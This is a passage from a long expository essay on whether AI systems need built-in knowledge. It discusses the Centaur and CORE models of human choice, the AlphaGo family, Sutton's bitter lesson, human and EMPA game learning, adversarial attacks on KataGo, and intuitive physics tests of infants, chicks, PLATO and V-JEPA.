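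Centaur had a similar problem. It predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than an instruction-following version of Llama did. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama adapted more like the simulated learner.

In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have longer to benefit from what they find. Namazova and colleagues did not find this effect in Centaur's own choices, although the task was in Psych-101. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation and reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.12 against 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. A model can match people's scores without exploring as they do, but the two teams' findings about exploration are hard to reconcile.

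Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. The player must discover an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did. It kept using old rules after they had changed, and it also abandoned rules that were still correct.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur had human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and Bowers said it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

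Centaur was trained on choices, not on producing reaction times, so the second failure is only weak evidence against its account of choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took. A statistical model based on that uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% with the cognitive models. But they had claimed that Centaur could simulate people in any experiment that can be described in natural language, and Bowers's results count against that claim.

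### Prediction without a theory

Bowers and his colleagues have a more basic objection, summarised in the title *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They consider Psych-101 a valuable resource but don't think that predicting behaviour well amounts to explaining it. Bowers compares an analogue clock with a digital one. Both can show the right time, but knowing how one works doesn't explain how the other does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly criticises the inference that a model that matches human behaviour shares its underlying mechanisms.

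Binz and colleagues could predict brain scans of people doing a task more accurately from Centaur's internal states than from Llama's. This is some evidence about what happens inside Centaur. It shows that the internal states and the scans share information, but a brain and a language model could still process that information differently. The paper's conclusion is also more modest than its critics sometimes imply, because it leaves turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step.

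The same paper shows how a model that contains no theory of behaviour might help researchers find one. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original study's theories but much worse than Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted well and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that weighed the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability fitted as well as Centaur did, and a person could read and test it.

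Oh and Gobet take a similar view of such models. Unlike ACT-R and Soar, these models specify no mechanism, but they give an estimate of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory still has to explain.

### CORE, a successor built from psychological principles

In October 2026, two of Centaur's creators returned to specifying the mechanism themselves. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) call Centaur a "black-box" model and introduce a replacement named CORE. It has 452,608 weights, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur, and was not pretrained on ordinary text.

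CORE consists of six layers of memory. Each stores the difference between what it predicted and what came next, an idea from theories of animal learning. For a single remembered number, the rule reduces to

new memory = a × old memory + b × (input − a × old memory)

where a sets how much survives forgetting and b is the learning rate. If the memory is 50 points, the new result is 60, a is 1 and b is 0.4, the memory becomes 54. CORE sets a and b afresh at each step, depending on the context.

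Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about seven million choices from 137 experiments. On new sessions of those experiments, CORE's average penalty was about 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur, and CORE did better in 47 of 62 studies. They don't report retraining Centaur on the same data, so the difference in training may account for part of the gap. A fairer comparison is with a small Transformer, the standard design for language models, which they did train on the same data. Its average penalty was about 0.55, and it did worse than CORE in all 62 studies.

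This is good evidence that the right built-in structure helps a model predict people. It is less clear that ideas from psychology were responsible. Cutting the six layers to one hurt performance by far the most, and nearly all modern neural networks have many layers. Removing forgetting, or storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors, hurt it much less. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that memory systems very like CORE's already existed in machine learning.

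They also gave CORE the test that Namazova and colleagues had set for Centaur, letting CORE make its own choices. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies, including all 11 on exploration. It did worst on language and social judgement, with 7 of 12, probably because those tasks require knowledge from outside the laboratory. Binz and Schulz admit that although the principles are interpretable, the computations CORE learns are not.

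### Whether fitting a model to people makes it more intelligent

Everything so far concerns how well a model predicts or imitates people. There is little evidence on whether the human data also made the model better at learning and reasoning, which someone choosing a starting point for general intelligence needs to know.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama on six standard tests for language models. They found no significant difference on five, which included school mathematics, science questions and common sense. Centaur did better on the sixth, which measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, but with six tests there is about a 12% chance that at least one would show a difference that large by luck. Centaur also scored higher than Llama on six tasks from cognitive psychology. Its lead was clear only on three, a probability task and two gambling tasks, which were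 much like the tasks it had trained on.

Other results are less favourable. Llama adapted better than Centaur in the task where the odds swapped. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, sought to find out whether human data had improved Centaur, but judged the model unsuitable for the test because it so often failed to follow instructions on some items.

The goals of predicting human behaviour and building a general intelligence also conflict. Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. Binz and colleagues counted this as a success because human participants had shown the same weakness, but it would be a defect in a general intelligence. Conversely, the Psych-201 study found that training models either to reason or to follow instructions made them worse at predicting people. For instruction-following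 Qwen models, the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Human data could still be a good starting point, since a system could begin by imitating people and later stop making their errors. To find out, researchers would have to fit one copy of a language model to human choices, leave another unchanged, give both the same further training, and compare how quickly they learn unfamiliar tasks. None of these studies made that comparison. The available records would also limit what such a test could find, because the experiments behind CORE typically last less than an hour, and much of what people learn takes months or years.

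## Learning games from nothing: AlphaGo Zero and its successors

Nobody has tested whether records of human choices give a system like Centaur a better start at learning new tasks, but a similar comparison exists for the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one Go program that began by imitating human players and another that never saw a human game. The second became the stronger player.

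In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The rules are short, but there are far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all.

### How AlphaGo used human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, had two neural networks. DeepMind trained the *policy network* to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It trained the *value network* to estimate who would win from a given position, using games that the policy network played against itself.

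AlphaGo chose its moves by exploring possible continuations. The policy network selected moves to consider, and the value network evaluated the resulting positions. AlphaGo also played many continuations to the end with a faster, cruder policy that relied on handwritten features of Go. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

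When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues added in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human examples may limit how good a system can become. AlphaGo Zero therefore started from random weights, without human games or handwritten features. It also used one network instead of two.

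### How the search teaches the network

The network takes the current position and the seven before it as input. It outputs a probability for each of 362 moves, including passing, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

At first both outputs are useless. They improve because a search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network does alone, and training makes the network imitate the search. The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations over many simulations. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest score:

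score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is how many times the search has tried it, and T is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

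Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and the search has tried it 59 times with an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/60 = 0.20. The network gave move B a probability of only 10%, but its four tries have averaged 0.15, so it scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.35 and the search tries it next. If B keeps leading to good positions, it might receive 1,200 of 1,600 simulations, and the search would then give it a probability of 75%. Training would move the network's estimate for B from 10% towards 75%, so the next search would start from a better guess.

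The whole process is a loop:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For each position, the program stores the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner.
3. It trains the network to match both, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. The updated network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

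After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. Within three days it had rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer some variations they didn't know. But it was slow to learn about ladders, long chases across the board that people learn about early.

### The same network, taught by people and by itself

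After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise.

The 100–0 score is weak evidence for this because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

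They also made a fairer comparison by training an identical network on human games from an online Go server:

| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Strength in play | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves but worse at playing Go. According to the paper's table of errors, the self-taught network even predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, although the authors write the opposite in one sentence of their manuscript. But the comparison gave self-play one advantage, because the self-taught network could generate new games as it improved, while the other had a fixed collection.

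A builder might instead use human games only as a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master did this and beat top professionals 60–0 online. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the handwritten features and fast playouts. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. The head start hadn't given Master a lasting advantage, but the two programs differed in too many ways to conclude that the human games made Master weaker.

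Self-play needed far more games than a human does to learn. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. Much of the program's final strength came from its built-in search. After 40 days of training, the program had a rating of 5,185, but without search its network rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero left out

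Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means for play, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. DeepMind dropped this step in AlphaZero, which it introduced in December 2017, because chess and the Japanese game shogi don't have the same symmetries. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for Go, chess and shogi, using the same algorithm and nearly the same settings. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program with a handwritten method for judging positions. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

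AlphaZero still used the rules to work out the position after each simulated move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, had to learn to predict the consequences itself. One part of its network converts the board or screen into an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward after a given action, and a third produces move probabilities and a value. During training, the program compares its predictions several moves ahead with what happened in real play. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it contains the information MuZero needs to choose good moves.

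MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. The table shows what DeepMind supplied to each system for Go:

| Supplied by the builders | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Handwritten Go features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
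| Rules for imagining future positions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Marcus's case against the blank slate

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa* (a blank slate). Marcus considers this an overstatement, because the builders supplied the rules, the board's symmetries, convolution and tree search. He adds that most of the team already knew Go well, and that Fan Hui was a co-author.

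Silver and colleagues largely agree with Marcus on the facts. Their own paper lists the rules, the grid layout and the symmetries as the knowledge someone would have to replace to apply the system to another game. They disagree with him about tree search, which they regard as part of a general learning method and he counts as innate structure. Marcus points out that DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari games began with less. It received the screen, the score and the joystick moves, but no rules and no search. He suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go and failed, though he has no direct evidence. If the Atari system would have failed at Go, AlphaGo Zero owes part of its success to what its builders added.

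He also argues that the built-in structure was narrower than anything a person is born with. Someone who knows Go can play on a board of another size or try to lose, whereas AlphaZero might have to retrain from scratch to do either.

Marcus had proposed his own list of innate machinery in a debate with Yann LeCun at New York University on 5 October 2017. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, then led Facebook's AI research. The list has ten items, shown here with examples of what they might do:

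| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Representations of objects | Treating a cup as one thing, not as patches of colour |
| Structured, algebraic representations | Telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" |
| Operations over variables | Applying "x + 0 = x" to any number |
| A distinction between types and tokens | Telling your cup from cups in general |
| Sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals | Following a ball that rolls behind a sofa |
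| Affordances of objects | Recognising that a chair is something to sit on |
| Contiguity in space and time | Expecting a ball not to jump across the room |
| Causality | Telling what caused a noise from what merely preceded it |
| Translational invariance | Recognising a face anywhere in a picture |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Deciding whether a reward is worth the effort |

Marcus later thought he should have included time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. By his account, the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun replied that none of it needed to be innate. Marcus finds this odd because LeCun is best known for his work on convolution, which builds in translational invariance. In 1989 LeCun had justified this approach by arguing that a system needs prior knowledge of a task to generalise well.

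LeCun's and Marcus's positions are compatible if convolution is useful but not necessary, as a later experiment suggests. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested an image network without the usual convolutional layers. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after pretraining on up to 300 million. The results support both LeCun's claim that a network can do without most of this prior and Marcus's claim that building it in saves data. Even this network had some of the prior built in, since it cut each image into patches and processed them all with the same weights.

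### Which objections MuZero meets

MuZero largely answers the objection about rules. It still received the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game, but it searched without being given the rules. It also surprised anyone who, like Marcus, expected that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero did need extra machinery to learn a model, but it needed no knowledge of any particular game's rules.

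DeepMind kept tree search in AlphaGo Zero's successors, so they do not answer the objection that it was built in rather than learned. They also lack a person's flexibility, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game and trained it only to achieve the goal set for it.

Marcus also doubted that these methods would carry over to games such as Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues tested this on a version without conversation in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Self-play without human data produced superhuman play with two players, but with the full seven it produced a strategy incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. A good move in Diplomacy depends partly on what the other players expect, whereas a chess player can look for moves that are good against any opponent. A system that plays Diplomacy only against itself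 has no way to discover human conventions.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a lesson from such projects in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which improves results for a while before progress levels off. Eventually a general method overtakes theirs by using much more computing power for search or learning.

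Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton thinks this keeps happening because computing gets cheaper while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power. He wants builders to supply only methods for making discoveries and advises against building in ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which would exclude much of Marcus's list.

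Sutton argues by induction from past cases, but he chose cases in which a general method had already won and left out general methods that failed, such as Lenat's discovery programs. If a defender could explain those failures by saying the programs needed more computing power, no failure could ever count against the lesson. All four of his fields also offer either a perfect simulator or plenty of recorded data, along with a fairly clear measure of success, and a robot learning its way around a stranger's kitchen has none of these.

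The examples behind Sutton's lesson also include some built-in knowledge. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, evaluated positions using thousands of features that its builders had chosen with help from grandmasters. Sutton notes that modern vision systems still use convolution and certain invariances.

Events since 2019 provide a better test, because Sutton couldn't have selected them. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions in 2020, and in 2024 they released the first version with no handwritten rules for judging them. The image network without convolutional layers also fits his prediction. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions two more studies that support him, one of computer vision and one of reinforcement learning. The lesson has held up well where data is plentiful. But it doesn't specify when a general method will win, so it is of limited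 help to someone who has to build a system with today's data and computers.

### Brooks on the total cost

Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Cog, replied within about a week. In *A Better Lesson* he argues that "learning" systems still depend on human ingenuity and that Sutton leaves much of it out. People design the network and collect and label the training data. Brooks mentions a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and people can judge an object's colour under different lighting. Engineers could build in that ability or pay people to label enormous numbers of pictures, and Brooks regards both as ways of supplying knowledge.

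This point is strong for labelled images but weaker for AlphaGo Zero, which labelled its own training data by playing. Its design took a great deal of skilled work, but DeepMind could reuse most of it for chess and shogi, where handwritten knowledge of Go openings would have been useless. If we count the total cost, as Brooks recommends, general designs have an advantage because builders can spread that cost over many tasks.

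Brooks also expected a network without built-in translational invariance to need many orders of magnitude more computing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' network needed much more data, but it took less computing to train than the best convolutional networks they compared it with. Brooks's worry about the slowing improvement of chips has proved only partly justified, because companies continued to increase the computing power behind their largest systems, mainly by buying more chips and designing specialised ones. This spending supports his other complaint, that the approach puts leading research beyond the budgets of individuals and most universities. The added computing power also doesn't explain why people can learn from far fewer examples.

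### Familiar objects in disguise

Part of the explanation is that people don't start a new game from nothing. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much their prior knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed its appearance to hide particular kinds of information, while keeping the underlying game the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal:

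| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Ladders and platforms hard to tell from empty space | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
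| All these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players did worst when they couldn't tell where the objects were or expect things that looked alike to behave alike. These general expectations mattered more than specific knowledge, such as what keys are for. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire them roughly in order of importance, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months.

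To check whether the disguises had simply made the pictures more confusing, Dubey and colleagues gave similar disguises of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning agent with no knowledge of objects. Its performance hardly changed, except that it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolution builds in the expectation that they will. In an early pair of games, people took about 3,000 actions on average when the pictures were meaningful and 6,500 when they were not, while the agent took about four million in both.

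The experiment shows that prior knowledge is valuable, but not that it is innate, since adults have spent decades learning about objects and have probably played many hours of video games. Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, thirty people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, because reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

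### Starting with objects and agents

If people play well because they expect a world of objects and agents, a program given similar assumptions should also learn quickly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents such a program, called EMPA. It starts with a language for describing how each kind of object in a game moves (for example, at random or in pursuit of something), what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses.

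EMPA isn't given the correct description of a new game, so it searches for the one that best explains what it has observed. It learns by planning ways to bring together kinds of objects it hasn't yet observed touching. If a blue block destroys the player, EMPA predicts that all blue blocks will, and avoids them. It also uses its current description to simulate future moves, and it breaks a distant goal into smaller ones, such as getting the key before going to the exit.

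With ten kinds of objects, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games, but it is still a strong prior. By the standard bound, a learner choosing from a finite list of that length needs at most about 1,790 random examples, with 5% tolerances for error and for the chance of failure. EMPA can often learn from fewer examples because it chooses its own experiments.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so people couldn't recognise keys or monsters. Efficiency was measured by how many levels a player completed and how few steps it took. EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs, in either direction, on 79. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and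 more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA failed on many games when its directed exploration was replaced with mostly random exploration.

EMPA's advantage was partly due to the test. The games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses, so the correct hypothesis was nearly always available to it. It also received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in an image. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might work less well in a world that fits its assumptions less closely, and they don't claim that the knowledge must be built in by hand. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, cite a similar result for AXIOM, a program that mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps. AXIOM comes from VERSES, the company where Da Costa works.

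Systems with less built-in knowledge have also become more efficient. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, had a median score slightly above that of human testers on 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each. It learned from the screen and started with no list of objects or interactions. These results can't rank it against EMPA, because the two systems played different games and received different inputs. But they show that much of DDQN's inefficiency came from a poor learning method, not from the lack of a theory of objects.

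### Positions that self-play misses

A program that learns only from its own games can have serious gaps in its knowledge, even if it plays better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022 by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes such a gap in KataGo, a very strong open-source program that learns mainly by self-play. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It won by creating unusual positions with large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe from capture. A human expert learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

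Self-play probably didn't expose the problem because neither copy of the program had learned to exploit it, so such positions rarely came up. A person who understands capture can apply the same rule to a ring as to any other shape. Marcus could reasonably take the program's failure to do so as a sign that the networks had learned many patterns without fully learning the general concept. But building in more knowledge of Go did not reliably prevent the problem, since KataGo already received extra information about the board, including which groups were close to capture.

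Its developers responded by adding examples of the troublesome positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three, usually with another version of the ring strategy.

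## How objects behave: built in or learned from video

Nearly every list of what a mind should start with, including Marcus's and McCarthy's, contains some form of the expectation that objects persist when out of sight, stay solid and move continuously. Psychologists have looked for this expectation in babies and newly hatched chicks. More recently, AI researchers have looked for it in neural networks, both with and without a built-in way of representing objects.

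### What babies look at

Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists time how long babies look at things. In the *violation-of-expectation* method, a researcher typically shows a baby one event until the baby loses interest, then shows two variations, one possible and one impossible. If babies tend to look longer at the impossible one, psychologists infer that it violated the babies' expectations.

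Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985). The babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. The researchers then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full half-circle, including the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen the full swing many times. Baillargeon later reported the same effect in some babies of three and a half months.

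In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke and her colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen towards a barrier. Babies of two and a half months looked longer if the screen lifted to show the ball on the far side of the barrier. But young babies in the same set of experiments gave no sign of expecting objects to obey gravity or inertia. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of continuity that babies also pass at two and a half months, in which an object goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

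These ages are early, but a baby who is awake for nine hours a day has already had nearly 700 hours to look around by two and a half months.

A long look can also have other causes. The drawbridge's impossible event contained more movement than the possible one, and babies like movement. In *The Drawbridge Phenomenon* (1999), Susan Rivera and her colleagues reported that babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was impossible. Baillargeon had found no such preference in her control experiments, which had no box in the screen's path. Total looking time also doesn't show where or when a baby reacts. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites one study in which babies' looks at particular regions revealed a reaction that their total looking time did not, and another that followed changes in babies' pupils from moment to moment.

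Many laboratories have found looking-time effects with hidden objects, but usually with only a few dozen babies each. A much larger replication, ManyBabies 4, tested a different part of core knowledge, the understanding of agents. Babies in that study chose a character who had helped another climb a hill about as often as one who had got in the way. This result is a reason to want the object studies replicated on the same scale, though it doesn't refute them, since they use other methods.

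### Chicks that have seen almost nothing

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. Soon after hatching, a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object, even a piece of plastic, and follows it.

Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara used this habit in *Intuitive Physical Reasoning about Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks* (2011). They raised each chick alone with a small object. Later they made the object disappear and let the chick choose between two screens, only one of which had the right height, width or slant to hide it. The chicks went to that screen, even if they had never been able to touch the object.

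*Using Automated Controlled Rearing to Explore the Origins of Object Permanence* (Aditya Prasad, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood, 2019) shows that experience still matters. The chicks lived in chambers with displays that showed virtual objects. Within days they behaved as if a hidden object still existed, even if they had never seen one object pass behind another. But chicks whose objects moved in jumps did not develop this ability.

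A chick therefore doesn't have to see objects hidden and revealed to learn that they persist, but it does seem to need to see them move smoothly. This fits Sloman and Chappell's third option, an inherited learning system prepared for a certain kind of world, better than it fits a blank slate or a complete innate theory of objects. But chicks are competent almost from hatching, so human babies may start with less.

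### PLATO starts with objects

Piloto and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, turned the infant experiments into a test for machines and built a network called PLATO to take it. PLATO doesn't have to find the objects in a scene. The simulator that draws each video supplies an outline of every object and keeps track of which is which from frame to frame. PLATO has to learn what the objects look like and how they move:

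1. The program uses the outlines to cut a frame into one image per object.
2. One network compresses each image into a code of 16 numbers.
3. A second network, with a separate memory for each object, predicts every object's next code from its own history and its interactions with the others.
4. The program turns the predicted codes back into a picture and compares it with the real next frame. The sum of the squared differences over the whole video is its *surprise*.

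The test videos come in sets of four. Piloto and colleagues took two possible videos that shared a frame and swapped their endings at that frame to make two impossible ones. The possible and impossible videos contain the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network needs to use longer stretches of video to tell them apart. It passes if the two impossible videos produce more surprise than the two possible ones.

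For comparison, they built a version that compressed the whole scene into a single code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes together. It had about four million more weights than PLATO. A coin toss would score 50%:

| Concept | PLATO | Version without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Inertia (no sudden changes of direction) | 73% | 69% |
| Persistence | 68% | 51% |
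| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Unchanging properties, such as shape | 66% | 49% |

PLATO's advantage over the version without objects was largest on solidity and smallest on inertia. The version without objects did no better than chance on persistence, solidity and unchanging properties. PLATO also did well, without retraining, on another group's videos, which included a version of Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment.

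The training set contained 300,000 short simulated videos of objects rolling, colliding, stacking and falling into containers, but none of the test events. With only 50,000 of these videos, PLATO still averaged 75%. Piloto and colleagues equate the 50,000 videos with 28 hours of visual experience and the full set with 52 days, but these figures are inconsistent, because at the first rate the full set would last only a week. They also reduced the training data only for the network that predicts motion, so the 28 hours doesn't cover all the video PLATO used to learn to see and predict.

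The infant researcher Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial to accompany the paper, told Scientific American that the comparison showed that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far." That fairly describes the version without objects, but the experiment can't show that a better learner would need to be given objects. Piloto and colleagues say that other researchers have developed ways to discover and track objects from video alone. They also noticed in preliminary work that PLATO's advantage was much smaller when the training videos resembled the tests. The division into objects seems to have helped most when the tests differed from the training videos, as one would expect of a good prior.

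### V-JEPA starts without them

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA (video joint embedding predictive architecture), a network with no built-in representation of objects. V-JEPA came from Meta, where LeCun, a co-author of the paper, then worked.

V-JEPA learns from video clips about three seconds long, with large blocks hidden. An *encoder* converts the visible parts into a representation, a long list of numbers, and a *predictor* uses it to estimate the representation of the hidden parts. The program compares this estimate with what a second encoder produces for those parts from the complete clip, then adjusts the weights of the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference. The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first one's.

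V-JEPA predicts an abstract representation of a video rather than its individual pixels. In a video of a tree in the wind, the movement of every leaf is impossible to predict, yet a network that predicts pixels spends much of its training trying. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out the individual leaves and still represent the tree. Its designers chose to divide the video into small patches and to make predictions in this abstract form, but they did not build in the idea that the world contains objects.

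To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues gave the trained network the first few frames of a stretch of video and had it predict the representation of the rest:

surprise = |predicted representation − actual representation|

The bars mean the size of the difference, summed over all the numbers in the representation. The researchers computed this sum along the whole video and took the average. For object permanence videos, the average was about 0.57 when the event was impossible and 0.56 when it was possible. Such a small gap is useful only because the two videos in a pair are otherwise identical.

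V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes that tests object permanence, continuity and shape constancy. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. A network that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA was good at detecting when an object vanished or changed shape, but it was not significantly better than an untrained network on solidity and collisions.

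These figures are favourable because, for GRASP and InfLevel, the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave the best score for each principle. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP. The set-ups may differ, but a score that can fall to chance when another group runs the test is weak evidence.

Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA on smaller amounts of video. A version trained on 128 hours, a random 0.1% of a collection of online tutorials, still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. They concluded that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. But the network processed each of those hours about 2,000 times during training, which adds up to about 30 years of video. The kind of video also mattered, since a network trained on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close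 to chance.

### A harder test

Garrido, LeCun's co-author, also worked on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), the test that did most to weaken this conclusion. It uses a modern game engine to create realistic scenes with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. Objects disappear from view for longer than in the earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene has two physically possible videos and two impossible ones. For example, a ball can keep rolling straight along an empty path, but not if bricks block the way.

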